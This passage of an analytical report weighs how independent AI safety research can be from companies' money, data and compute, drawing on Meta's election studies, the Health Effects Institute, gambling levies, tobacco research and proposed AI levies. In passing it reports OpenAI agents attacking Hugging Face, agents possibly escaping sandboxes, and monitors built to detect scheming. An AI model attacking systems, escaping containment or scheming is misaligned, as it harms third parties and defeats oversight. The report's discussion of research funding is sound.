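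They could run experiments that would have been practically impossible without Meta. In one, they removed political advertisements from some users' feeds for six weeks before the election. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports that this had no detectable effect on polarisation, political knowledge or turnout in samples totalling almost 63,000 people.

Meta paid for the project, but the academics took no money from the company. The academics had the final say on how to design the studies and interpret the results. Meta employees ran the analyses on the raw user data, which the academics never held. The academics could check the code and watch Meta's researchers work on a shared screen.

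Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project for three years and attended more than 500 hours of meetings. He described his conclusions to Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. Wagner judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but did not think other companies and universities should copy the arrangement, which he called "independence by permission".

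Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds. The academics could study what happened when people saw posts in chronological order, but Meta would not let them invent new features and test whether these reduced polarisation. This limited the research to changes that Meta was willing to make.

Because Meta controlled the data, the academics also had to rely on what its staff told them. One team asked for data on who followed whom and was told it couldn't have any. After *Science* accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer more. He could not tell whether this was an example of that or a simple misunderstanding.

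Meta's researchers recommended finishing the experiments first. They expected the experiments to show the smallest effects, but experiments were also the easiest to analyse, which was a legitimate reason to start with them. The resulting papers led to headlines suggesting that Facebook was not to blame for political division. Nick Clegg, a senior Meta executive, presented the results as further evidence that the company's platforms alone did not cause harmful polarisation. *Science* objected to his interpretation, and Wagner agreed that some of Clegg's claims went further than the papers.

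The researchers said they had the final say over their conclusions, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Facebook’s Algorithm Is ‘Influential’ but Doesn’t Necessarily Change Beliefs, Researchers Say*. In a later paper, quoted in beSpacific's *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024), they called their access unprecedented and pointed to "extensive safeguards" for the integrity of the research. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) went further, crediting them with "full operational and intellectual independence".

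The researchers' reply makes a persuasive case that readers can trust the published findings, and Wagner agrees. But it doesn't answer his objection that Meta decided which data and experiments were available. Meta's claim of full independence is too strong because the company could rule out some research questions, even though the academics controlled what they wrote.

Refusing Meta's money helped protect the academics, but it was expensive because they relied on their own universities' resources for research assistants and public relations. Wagner points out that many researchers in other countries could not have afforded to do the same.

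### Usage data from AI companies

OpenAI now offers economists a similar collaboration, but with weaker protection for their independence. Under its call for proposals (OpenAI, 2026), each project receives $25,000, plus $7,500 a month for an assistant, and access to approved usage data under a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers control the design and analysis, but they must share intermediate findings with OpenAI and coordinate publication through an agreed review process meant to ensure accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context".

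In the Meta project, the outside researchers took no company money, and the original rules kept results from executives until shortly before publication. OpenAI's published terms, which it describes as preliminary, do not specify whether it could block a paper, so that will depend on the contracts. A request to add "context" could mean correcting a misleading statistic or softening an unwelcome conclusion.

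The programme studies AI's economic effects, but safety researchers would need similar data to study how people use chatbots in real life. OpenAI says it will not share conversations under any circumstances. This protects users, but it also prevents a psychologist from using the programme to study whether a chatbot encourages delusions. Volunteers could instead give researchers their own chat histories, which would not require an agreement with the company. But volunteers may differ from other users, and people in the worst distress may be the least likely to take part.

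### Public computers

Public computing can reduce researchers' dependence on AI companies, especially if they use it to run open models. The US National AI Research Resource, which the National Science Foundation launched as a pilot in 2024, gives researchers computing time and other resources. Some of these are credits donated by AI developers, so the programme still partly depends on companies. Longpre and colleagues suggested that the programme could also help decide which researchers should have protected access to models.

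Britain has a publicly funded supercomputer, Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, but it is not reserved for safety research. NVIDIA's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action* describes start-ups backed by a government fund that use it to build commercial AI, including one that is training a large model to write software. A public owner can put safety first, but it may prefer economic growth. The Paris Peace Forum notes that public computing remains a fraction of what industry has, and that little of it is set up for realistic tests of hacking ability.

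### Nvidia's pledge

On 14 October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised British researchers computing worth $250 million over five years for work on the safety and security of AI agents. That is $50 million (about £37 million) a year, compared with AISI's planned budget of £60 million a year. The comparison overstates Nvidia's contribution, because Nvidia valued the computing itself.

Most of the computing power will go to the wider British research community. The rest will support Imperial College London and the government-funded BOLD and SOFAIR laboratories. Researchers will use machines in Britain owned by Nvidia's cloud partners, but Nvidia has not yet agreed on the providers or the commercial terms.

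| | Public allocation | Nvidia's pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | A public body, following government priorities | Not yet announced |
| How long does it last? | As long as the machine works and the government pays to run it | Five years |
| What are the strings? | Set by the public programme | Only agent safety and security, on Nvidia partners' machines |

Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells chips to companies that build AI agents, and it expects some of the research to use OpenShell, its own software for running agents securely. If a team found that agents could easily escape from OpenShell, the finding would help Nvidia's engineers but could make the software harder to sell. In its announcement, Nvidia neither claimed a right to approve papers nor promised researchers the freedom to publish them.

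Isambard-AI, a public machine, also runs on Nvidia chips, but Nvidia has already sold them and can't take them back if it dislikes a result. The company will supply the donated computing year by year, so a research group that depends on it has more reason to worry about offending Nvidia.

The computing will also be of little use unless someone pays researchers to use it. If each researcher needed $100,000 of computing a year, Nvidia's gift could supply 500 researchers. British public programmes may give outside safety researchers roughly £22 million a year, which would employ only about 275 people at £80,000 each, even if it paid for nothing else. Unless grants for salaries also grow, much of the computing may go to groups that already have money.

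## Should safety research be funded apart from the firms it studies?

Researchers can use a company's models or computers without taking its money, and some people think all safety researchers should refuse such funding. Others would allow it if a firewall stopped the company from controlling the work, and still others want researchers and companies to work closely together. The choice matters most for research that judges a company's product, because the company has a direct interest in the result, and less for research that develops a general method, such as a way to trace how a model reaches its answers.

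### Full separation

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, comes close to full separation from the firms it studies. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that METR takes no money from AI companies, their executives or "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions". It has also declined donations that this rule would allow, to protect its "actual and perceived impartiality".

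One argument for such rules is that regulators and courts need evidence that wasn't funded by an interested party. Suppose a family sues a chatbot's developer over a teenager's suicide, and the developer paid for the only study of how the chatbot responds to suicidal users. Even if the study is excellent, the family's lawyer will point out who funded it, and the jury will have no easy way to judge its quality. Anthropic accepts a version of this argument. Its revised safety policy of February 2026 recommends that large developers commission outside bodies to review their safety claims, and requires that the reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic.

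Courts and regulators use evidence from interested parties. Each side in a lawsuit usually pays its own expert witnesses, and the other side's lawyers can question them. Medicines regulators base drug approvals largely on trials that manufacturers funded, but they set standards for those trials and can demand the data. Few AI regulators can yet do the same, so for now the source of funding matters more for a chatbot study than for a drug trial.

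Researchers may also avoid questions that threaten their next grant. A professor who pays two doctoral students from a developer's gift may, without being asked, study false answers in general rather than that developer's protections for children. How often this happens in AI safety is unknown, although medical research gives some reason to expect it. The best argument against excluding companies is that any large funder, including a foundation, can have this effect, so it may be better to have several funders.

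The public may discount even sound research if it distrusts the funder. A commenter quoted in Transformer warned that groups taking money from AI company employees risk "losing public credibility", because critics could portray them as lobbyists for the companies' shareholders. But some people trust the companies too much. A policy manager at a non-profit told Bo and colleagues that everyone assumes AI companies know what they are talking about because they have the best scientists, even though the companies have commercial reasons to make their models look robust. Separate funding would help with both problems only if readers could tell which studies received it.

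### Company money behind a firewall

The main moral argument for taking companies' money is that those who create a risk should pay to study it. A frontier developer earns revenue from its models, while the public bears part of the risk. If only taxpayers and charities fund safety research, they are in effect subsidising the developer. But this argument does not show that the payment should be voluntary. A compulsory charge would also make companies pay, without leaving the amount to their goodwill.

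Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and critic of effective altruism, told Transformer that he would be "very enthusiastic" if Anthropic's employees used the money they plan to donate "to make their own industry better", because they know more about it than about any other cause. But he thinks that paying people to hold you accountable is risky, and that companies will struggle to resist competitive pressure unless the whole industry has to answer to someone.

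Supporters of company money can also point to how little governments spend. US federal grants for studying misinformation and disinformation totaled $267 million over the four years of the Biden administration, according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, or about $67 million a year. Meta alone spent $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024. Most of that did not go to studying harm, but 1% of it would be more than six times the yearly federal grants.

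Without company money, some studies may never happen. One researcher whom Bo and colleagues interviewed had a complete proposal for a neuroscience study of how people interact with AI, estimated to cost $300,000, but could not run it after losing a major grant. OpenAI's $7.5 million for the Alignment Project would pay for 25 such studies.

The best argument against relying on a firewall is that it can stop a company from choosing projects but not from leaving the fund. The company can read what the fund publishes and then decide whether to contribute again. OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money, and a fund manager who could lose that share of the next budget may hesitate to back a project that might embarrass a donor. A multi-year commitment would delay this pressure but not remove it.

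### Close partnership

Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision of Anthropic's safety policy, has argued for encouraging companies to adopt more safety measures that "don't slow them down", according to Transformer. This is a good argument for partnership with companies. The most relevant systems are inside them, and a researcher who works with the people training a model may get a fault fixed before release. An outsider who writes about the finished model may have to persuade a company that has already moved on to the next one.

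Bak-Coleman and colleagues worry a great deal about company influence, but they reject "an absolute firewall between industry and academia". Collaboration gives academics data they could not otherwise get and helps their ideas reach products.

After OpenAI's agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research to investigate. One Redwood scientist and two METR researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Without that access, outsiders would have struggled to reconstruct what the agents did. The case also suggests that researchers can work with a company without taking company money, since METR takes none and Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving the previous November. But OpenAI chose the investigators and could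 have refused to let anyone in.

Karnofsky's argument is weakest for findings that call for a delay. Companies have little reason to reject safety measures that cost them nothing, so partnership should work well for those. But researchers who conclude that a model should not go on sale need influence that the company can't take away. Some critics call his view motivated reasoning, but questioning his motives does not show that he is wrong.

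Partners also depend on what a company tells them. Academics who joined Social Science One, an earlier data-sharing scheme with Meta, waited almost two years for the data. They had written several papers before anyone discovered that a large group of users was missing. The papers published from the 2020 election studies did not disclose that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the research. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting air filters to factories only while someone measures their pollution. Meta may have introduced the measures to calm a tense election rather than to influence the research, but readers needed to know about them.

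Another Meta project, on teenagers' well-being, gives four outside teams data on how young people use its platform but bars them from asking which posts the teenagers saw. In its own research, Meta had found that content related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of the feeds of teenagers with body image problems, compared with 3.3% for others. The outside teams cannot check whether such posts do harm.

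Bo and colleagues suggest that non-profits could act as neutral intermediaries and arrange access to company data for academics, who would work under independent ethics review. The proposal depends on the non-profits being neutral, and many rely on donors who have invested in AI companies.

### Foundations' ties to AI companies

Coefficient Giving, the field's largest private funder, has had close ties to both OpenAI and Anthropic. Under its old name, Open Philanthropy, it gave $30 million in 2017 to OpenAI, then a little-known non-profit laboratory, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025). Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. He later joined Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president (Fortune, 2025).

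Coefficient's main donors also help govern it. Cari Tuna chairs the organisation, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, and Dustin Moskovitz sits on its board. They give through their foundation, Good Ventures, which has no staff of its own. The foundation's only other board member is Divesh Makan, a partner at the investment firm ICONIQ Capital, according to Good Ventures' *Governance*. ICONIQ led Anthropic's $13 billion funding round in September 2025. Recipients should know about this tie, though it does not show that Makan influences grants for AI safety.

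Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. He and Tuna moved a stake worth $500 million into a non-profit vehicle in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*, a machine-compiled page whose figures should be treated with caution. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and about $1.5 trillion when it went public. If the $500 million figure is right, the stake would have been worth roughly $2 billion or more at the IPO price, ignoring any sales and dilution.

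Moving the shares to a non-profit should prevent the couple from profiting personally, but their giving would still depend on Anthropic's success. If a critical study lowered the share price by 1%, a $2 billion holding would lose $20 million, about 11 times Coefficient's average AI safety grant in 2025. Because the loss would reduce future donations rather than the donors' own wealth, the conflict of interest is real but weaker than with a private shareholding.

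Moskovitz made his original fortune at Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, also develops AI models. It is unclear how much Meta stock he still owns. According to Longterm Wiki, Bloomberg stopped counting his shares in 2025 because company filings no longer confirmed that he held them.

Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, asked Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, about the impression that Coefficient was the "Anthropic Foundation". Berger said it definitely was not, and that Coefficient did not have the same personal stakes as others in the dispute between Anthropic and OpenAI. He also said of AI companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". His answer describes how Coefficient sees itself, but a published rule on grants that affect Anthropic would be more reassuring.

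Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of not funding her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests", according to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient. The lack of a grant is weak evidence for her claim, because Coefficient may doubt that campaigning for a pause works. Coefficient has acknowledged its large share of the field's funding and asked other donors to help "correct our blind spots".

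Jaan Tallinn, whose money the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes, led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, who funds Schmidt Sciences, also took part. Tallinn was an early backer of OpenAI too, according to Fortune (2020). He has described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety, and said he was open to improving it.

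The best defence of Tallinn's policy is that others would have bought the shares anyway, and few of them would have spent the profits on safety. But an investment can look like an endorsement, and an investor may find it awkward to criticise the company in public. The defence is also probably weaker for Anthropic's first funding round, when the company was new and had fewer investors to choose from.

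Researchers can also lose a foundation's support without any company being involved. In *An update from Good Ventures*, the foundation announced that it would stop funding a handful of subjects. These made up less than 5% of its yearly grants, but the change was serious for groups that depended on those grants.

Donations from Anthropic's employees would link safety funding more closely to the value of AI companies. TNW argues that if AI shares fell, the budget for outside scrutiny would shrink just as the need for it grew. That combination seems most likely if a serious accident caused the fall. Coefficient has some protection for now because most of its money has come from the Facebook fortune.

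Karnofsky has pointed out that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for non-profits that might review the company. Transformer asked several organisations about their rules and also described those of its own publisher, Tarbell:

| Organisation | Money from AI companies | Money from their employees |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Refuses | Refuses it from executives and people it works with on major risk decisions |
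| Epoch AI | Accepts | Not stated |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Refuses it from frontier developers | Refuses at present |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Not stated | No published conflict-of-interest policy |

METR's written rule would still allow a gift from an Anthropic engineer who is not involved in METR's work with the company. Anthropic would have no say over the gift, but the engineer's wealth may depend heavily on Anthropic's share price.

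### Are governments any more independent?

Some critics of AI companies want governments to do more of the research. Fortune (2026) quotes one of them, DeVaan, in a report on Anthropic's scheme to place fellows in non-profits. She thinks governments should study AI's benefits and harms instead of leaving this to the companies.

Governments don't depend on AI sales as developers do, but many want their AI industries to grow. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. The US Commerce Department assigned CAISI both to test models and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. A minister who hopes a developer will invest in the country may not welcome a harsh report on that developer's newest product.

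Government institutes also depend largely on companies' goodwill to test models before release. An institute that can't compel a developer to share a model has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. This does not mean that either institute has softened a report, but outsiders would find it hard to tell if one had. Berger told Smith that government institutes have struggled to keep their staff. An official who hopes to work for a developer may also not want to offend it.

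Political priorities can change before a research project is finished. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that the US government has recently reduced or ended its support for some research on social media, especially misinformation. A researcher who had refused company money in order to study platforms freely could therefore lose public money because of the subject. When the British government renamed its institute, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ministers may have good reasons to narrow an institute's work, but other funders then have to cover what it leaves out.

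Company funding can also affect who wins public grants, because it pays for extra papers that help a researcher compete for them. A public agency could end up favouring the researchers companies had chosen to fund, even if no company had contact with its reviewers.

Every funder has interests, so a mixture of funders may protect research from bias better than any single funder. A company that wants sales, a foundation that fears catastrophe and a government that wants economic growth would probably push research in different directions. If studies paid for by all three reach the same conclusion, one funder's preferences can't easily explain it.

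### Judging products and developing methods

Research that evaluates a firm's product needs more separation from the firm than research on general methods does, partly because its mistakes are harder to correct. Other scientists can try a general method on open models and will often find out if it does not work, but they may be unable to repeat a test of a commercial chatbot. A biased evaluation of a product could therefore go uncorrected for longer.

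A strict rule would also be less of an obstacle to product tests, many of which need only the access that any customer can buy. A team developing a new way to train models safely may need far more help from a company. It would make sense to let companies support such a team but not fund tests of their own products.

A benchmark, or standard set of test questions, can be both a general research tool and a test of a company's product. Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, with money from OpenAI, which could also see most of the problems and answers. Epoch disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a high score for its o3 model. Epoch later acknowledged that it should have been more open, and said that OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems. FrontierMath was a general research tool, but it became a product test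 once OpenAI used it to promote o3. Limits on a sponsor's access to such a benchmark have to be in place from the start, because later limits can't undo access the sponsor has already had.

Accident investigations are also judgments, and they can damage a company more than an ordinary test can. OpenAI picked METR and Redwood to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Both had reputations to protect, which gave them a good reason to be honest, but the public would have had even more reason to trust the result if someone else had picked them.

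### Where the sides disagree

Part of the disagreement is about a factual question, whether company money adds to other funding or replaces it. Suppose governments and foundations pay for 10 chatbot tests a year, each with a 30% chance of finding a serious fault. Companies then pay for another 10, but their researchers are more cautious, so each test has only a 20% chance. On average, the number of faults found rises from three to five. But if governments and foundations respond by stopping their own tests, it falls to two.

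Whether company money helps depends on how much it biases researchers and how much other funding it replaces. There are no good measurements of either for AI safety. Evidence on how often companies act on outside researchers' findings, with and without a partnership, would help settle whether those researchers should work closely with companies.

People who agree on all the numbers could still disagree about what to do. In the example, accepting company money leads to two more faults being found if the other funders keep paying. But when a chatbot has a serious fault, a company-funded test misses it 80% of the time, compared with 70% for a neutrally funded test, so a company-funded test that finds nothing is less reassuring. A scientist who wants to find as many faults as possible would take the money, while a regulator who plans to approve any product that passes one test would have good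 reason to refuse it.

Other disagreements are about fairness and trust, and better data would not resolve them. Someone who thinks companies owe the public the cost of studying their risks will still think so if charities can pay. METR's concern about perceived impartiality could also remain even if company money were proven to have no effect on results, just as a judge who owns shares in a company should not hear a case against it even if everyone who knows her is sure she would be fair.

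## How could companies pay without choosing the research?

Carmakers, gambling firms and cigarette companies have all paid for research into the harm their products do. How far they could steer it depended on who set the questions, selected the projects and controlled publication, and on what happened if a company stopped paying. AI developers have tried funding research this way on a small scale, through the AI Safety Fund. Politicians and academics have proposed many taxes on AI companies, but rarely to pay for safety research.

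### The Health Effects Institute

In the late 1970s the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the chief executives of car companies wanted research on air pollution that both sides could trust. In 1980 they launched the Health Effects Institute (HEI), a non-profit in Boston funded jointly by the EPA and vehicle makers. By 1986 its sponsors included 24 car and engine makers, according to *Air Quality Standards* (1986), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

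The Health Effects Institute separates its sponsors from its research with a board and two committees of scientists. The EPA administrator and the main industry sponsors have to agree on the board, which then appoints the committees without asking the sponsors. The Research Committee selects all studies by competition, and a separate Review Committee examines the results. The institute publishes every result, positive or negative, with the Review Committee's commentary.

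Separate committees are useful because scientists who choose a study have some reason to defend it. Suppose an AI version of the institute paid a university to test whether a chatbot makes lonely people lonelier. The committee that approved the plan might overlook a badly chosen comparison group. Reviewers who had no part in approving it would be more likely to object, and readers would see the objection next to the result. The chatbot's developer could criticise the study in public but not delay it.

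Sponsors keep some influence through the board. A carmaker could object to a board candidate known for attacking diesel engines, although the EPA could also object to one friendly to carmakers.

### The Six Cities reanalysis

The institute's best-known test involved a study it had not funded. Harvard researchers compared death rates in six American cities and found the rate was 26% higher in the most polluted, Steubenville, Ohio, than in the least polluted, Portage, Wisconsin. The EPA relied on this study and one by the American Cancer Society when it set limits on fine particles in 1997. Groups allied with the fossil fuel and tobacco industries tried to discredit the research, according to Inside Climate News.

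The critics wanted the raw data, but the researchers refused to give confidential health records to industry lawyers. The trade magazine Truckinginfo reported that the EPA negotiated a compromise in which HEI received the records instead. Harvard and the American Cancer Society then asked HEI to organise an independent reanalysis. According to the Health Effects Institute (2000), its board appointed an expert panel and chose the analysts by competition. Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa led the team from 1998 to 2000.

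Krewski's team first checked a sample of the original data and recalculated the published results. It found a programming error that had dropped about 1% of the follow-up time in the Six Cities study. Correcting the error added 14 deaths to the data and hardly changed the findings. The team then tested whether other statistical models gave similar results. The reanalysis confirmed the original findings, according to the Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2025).

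A commentator on Fox News objected that the reanalysis used essentially the same method as the American Cancer Society study and so shared its shortcomings, such as ignoring diet. This is partly fair, because nobody can adjust for something the original researchers did not measure well. But the commentator overlooked the second half of the reanalysis, in which the reanalysts tried other methods.

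Carmakers were paying part of the institute's costs when it confirmed research that supported tighter pollution limits. That is good evidence that the firewall worked under pressure, but it is only one case, and a very public one. If the institute avoided studying an awkward question, that would be harder to notice.

AI companies usually hold the data that academics want. An institute like HEI could receive a chatbot's usage records under a confidentiality agreement and let a competitively chosen team analyse them. This would give outsiders more control than they had in the 2020 election studies, where Meta's own staff ran the analyses. The institute could also check developers' claims. If a developer said its filter blocks 99% of requests for help with weapons, for example, the institute could re-mark the tests behind that figure.

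### When a sponsor pays less

HEI's recent accounts show that a government can be a less reliable sponsor than an industry. The EPA gave the institute $25 million for 2015 to 2020, or about $5 million a year. In the year to June 2025, EPA grants for HEI's air pollution programme fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million, while industry contributions stayed at about $5.3 million.

In *HEI Sponsors*, the Health Effects Institute describes its funding from the EPA and vehicle makers as typically balanced. In 2025, industry gave more than twice as much as the EPA did in air pollution grants, but the EPA also paid $5.1 million for energy research, which made it the larger funder overall. HEI Energy, the programme that does this research, has its own research and review committees.

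Losing a single company would probably do the institute little damage. The 2025 report lists 19 vehicle and engine makers, so the average contribution was at most about $276,000, or 2% of the institute's income. The *HEI Sponsors* page, which appears to be older, lists 24. Caterpillar, John Deere, Kia, Mazda and PACCAR are missing from the 2025 report, and the institute does not say why.

A similar institute for AI could not spread the cost so widely, because there are only a handful of frontier developers. If five companies each paid a tenth of the budget and a government paid the other half, the institute would lose 10% of its income if one company left. Even with 19 company sponsors, HEI spent $2.5 million more than it received in the year to June 2025, and it ended the year with net assets of $5.9 million.

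### Britain's gambling levy

Firms cannot withdraw from a statutory levy, which is a charge that the law imposes on an industry and reserves for a stated purpose. Britain introduced one for gambling in April 2025. Before that, the industry's regulator, the Gambling Commission, required operators to give money each year to organisations working on gambling harm, but did not set the amount. The charity GambleAware commissioned much of the work and has since closed, according to SBC News (2026).

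The charge depends on the type of business, according to the UK government's *Statutory gambling levy*. Most operators pay a percentage of the previous year's gross gambling yield, which is roughly customers' stakes minus the winnings paid out.

| Type of business | Rate |
|---|---|
| Online operators and gambling software | 1.1% |
| Casinos and betting shops | 0.5% |
| Racecourse bookmakers, bingo halls and adult gaming centres | 0.2% |
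| Family entertainment centres, pool betting and society lotteries | 0.1% |

The levy raised just under £120 million in its first year. Half goes to treatment, 30% to prevention and 20% to research. An online casino with a yield of £100 million pays £1.1 million, of which £220,000 goes to research.

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) receives most of the research money, and the Gambling Commission receives a small share. UKRI's *UK's largest independent gambling harms research centre launches* puts the research total for 2025/26 at £22.1 million. That is slightly less than 20% of £120 million, perhaps because UKRI used an earlier estimate of receipts. It is also about as much as British government programmes may give outside AI safety researchers each year.

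UKRI acted quickly, funding 32 rapid reviews of existing evidence, 19 research partnerships, four policy fellows and an evidence centre led by four universities. Some of the reviews cover restrictions on gambling marketing and sponsorship in sport, subjects a betting company would be unlikely to choose. But these are only awards so far, and it is too early to judge whether the research is better than what the voluntary system paid for.

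Gambling operators can also influence research without funding it. Times Higher Education's *Gambling research 'at risk of going backwards' despite new levy* reported criticism that UKRI's first calls left room for partners with gambling money. UKRI replied that its definition of an industry partner covered every sector, and that it would allow such collaboration only where the research needed it. Campaigner Will Prochaska welcomed the clarification but said that companies with a vested interest could still steer projects. An AI levy would have the same weakness if publicly funded researchers had to ask a developer for access.

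Changing to a levy can also disrupt work the old system supported. Charities told SBC News they were worried about the future of research, education and treatment. NHS England, which now commissions treatment, is being abolished.

### The Council for Tobacco Research

American cigarette companies set up the organisation that became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1954, as evidence linking smoking to cancer grew. On paper, its grants were well protected from company influence, because a board of outside scientists chose them. *Council for Tobacco Research*, a page on the campaigning wiki SourceWatch, quotes the council's promise of "complete scientific freedom" for recipients.

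During the 1970s and 1980s, the companies' lawyers also made "special project" grants to scores of scientists and research organisations without going through the scientific board, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Favored Scientists Got Cigarette Firm Funding* (1994). The report drew on internal documents from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. The grants went to favoured researchers whose work might help the companies defend themselves in court.

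*Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) used documents from the same company to examine how lawyers helped select projects and how the industry used the results to influence policy. In its case against the tobacco companies, the US Department of Justice (2003) argued that lawyers had recommended which special projects to approve. The government was a party to that lawsuit, but the internal documents support its argument about the lawyers' role. The companies agreed to dissolve the council in their 1998 settlement with American states.

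The council funded some ordinary science through its board, which made the special projects more useful to the companies because they shared the council's good reputation. An AI company could get a similar benefit without secrecy by giving $10 million to a fund with strict rules and another $10 million directly to researchers it likes, then describing the whole $20 million as support for independent research. A public register of every grant the company makes to outside researchers would let readers distinguish the two kinds of funding.

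The council also got all its money from the industry it studied. If its scientific board had investigated the harm from smoking too vigorously, the companies could have stopped paying, and no public partner would have kept the council going.

### The AI Safety Fund

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. That October it launched the AI Safety Fund with more than $10 million. The money came from the four companies, Eric Schmidt, Jaan Tallinn, and the Packard and Patrick J. McGovern foundations, according to Meridian Institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023).

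The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, initially ran the fund. The fund's advisers would include outside experts, people with grantmaking experience and experts from AI companies, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. The fund's main subject, set in the same announcement, was new ways to test models for dangerous capabilities. Companies therefore helped to choose the research questions and could advise on which proposals to fund, although an outside body managed the money.

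The fund awards grants to "independent researchers", in the words of the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. In practice it interprets the term broadly. In December 2025 the Forum announced 11 new recipients, which had received more than $5 million between them, or over $450,000 each on average. It had chosen them from more than 100 proposals, so about one in ten succeeded. They include:

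- four universities: Caltech, Morgan State, Illinois and Toronto
- research groups such as Apollo Research, FAR.AI and SecureBio
- companies such as Faculty AI and Nemesys Insights

Judging by their titles in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, these projects mostly concern biological weapons, hacking and AI agents. For example, Apollo Research is building monitors to detect when an agent is scheming, and the University of Illinois is testing the hacking risks of agents that can use a computer. No title names a company's product or mentions how chatbots affect their users. Even if the research is excellent, it may leave out the subjects most likely to embarrass the donors.

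In June 2025 the Meridian Institute announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund. This removed the only organisation separating the companies from the grants, though nothing suggests that the companies planned it. The Forum says it will spend what is left on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks. That may be a sensible use of a small sum, but it gives researchers less room to propose their own questions.

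The companies can weaken the fund without withdrawing from it, by letting the money run out. The Forum still gives the fund's total as more than $10 million, the same figure as in 2023, although its members' AI businesses have grown enormously since then.

### What would an AI levy raise?

OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion in September 2026, according to Axios, and Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and neither figure is audited. The table shows what a levy on the two companies would raise at those revenue levels. Its middle row uses 0.22%, the share of an online gambling operator's yield that goes to research (20% of 1.1%).

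| Rate | OpenAI | Anthropic | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $70m | $65m | $135m |
| 0.22% | $154m | $143m | $297m |
| 1% | $700m | $650m | $1.35bn |

Even the lowest rate would raise more than 13 times the AI Safety Fund's original sum every year. A 1% levy would raise more in a year than the low end of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026, and would take about seven and a half years to raise the $10 billion needed for the programme that RAND examined. The levy would add 20 cents to a $20 monthly subscription if the company passed all of it on to customers.

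Actual receipts would probably be lower at first. A revenue rate multiplies recent sales to cover a whole year, so it overstates the past year's sales when a company is growing. If monthly sales rose steadily from $3 billion in January to $6 billion in December, the December rate would be $72 billion a year, but sales for the year would total only $54 billion. A levy on the previous year's sales, like Britain's gambling levy, would then raise a quarter less than an estimate based on the December rate.

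A levy on revenue is more practical than one on profit. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are unprofitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax, according to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026). However, a loss-making company would have to pay a revenue levy with money raised from investors, which is one argument for starting nearer 0.1% than 1%.

### Who would be charged?

A levy on OpenAI and Anthropic alone would be unfair, because Google and Meta also build frontier models. But Google and Meta put AI into search engines and social networks that earn most of their money from advertising. A tax authority would have to decide how much of an advertisement's price comes from the model that helped choose it. Google could reasonably argue that the share is small, while rivals that sell subscriptions would pay the levy on nearly all their revenue.

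The levy can also count the same money twice when a cloud company resells access to a model. Suppose a bank pays a cloud company $100 to use a model and the cloud company passes $70 to the developer. If both owe the levy on their full receipts, the authority applies it to $170 of revenue from a $100 sale. The authority could avoid this by letting the cloud company deduct what it pays the developer.

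Ramzanali's list also includes a token tax, which would charge for each token (a word or part of a word) that a model processes. This tax could cover a model built into a search engine without anyone working out how much revenue the model earned. But the tax on a given length of answer would be as high for a cheap model as for an expensive one, and companies could respond by changing how they divide text into tokens.

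Developers of open-weight models would pay little under a revenue levy, because other people can run their models without paying them. This is a serious gap if the levy is meant to make those who create risks pay for research on those risks. A charge on training costs would close the gap, but it would also fall on universities unless the law exempted them.

### Avoidance across borders

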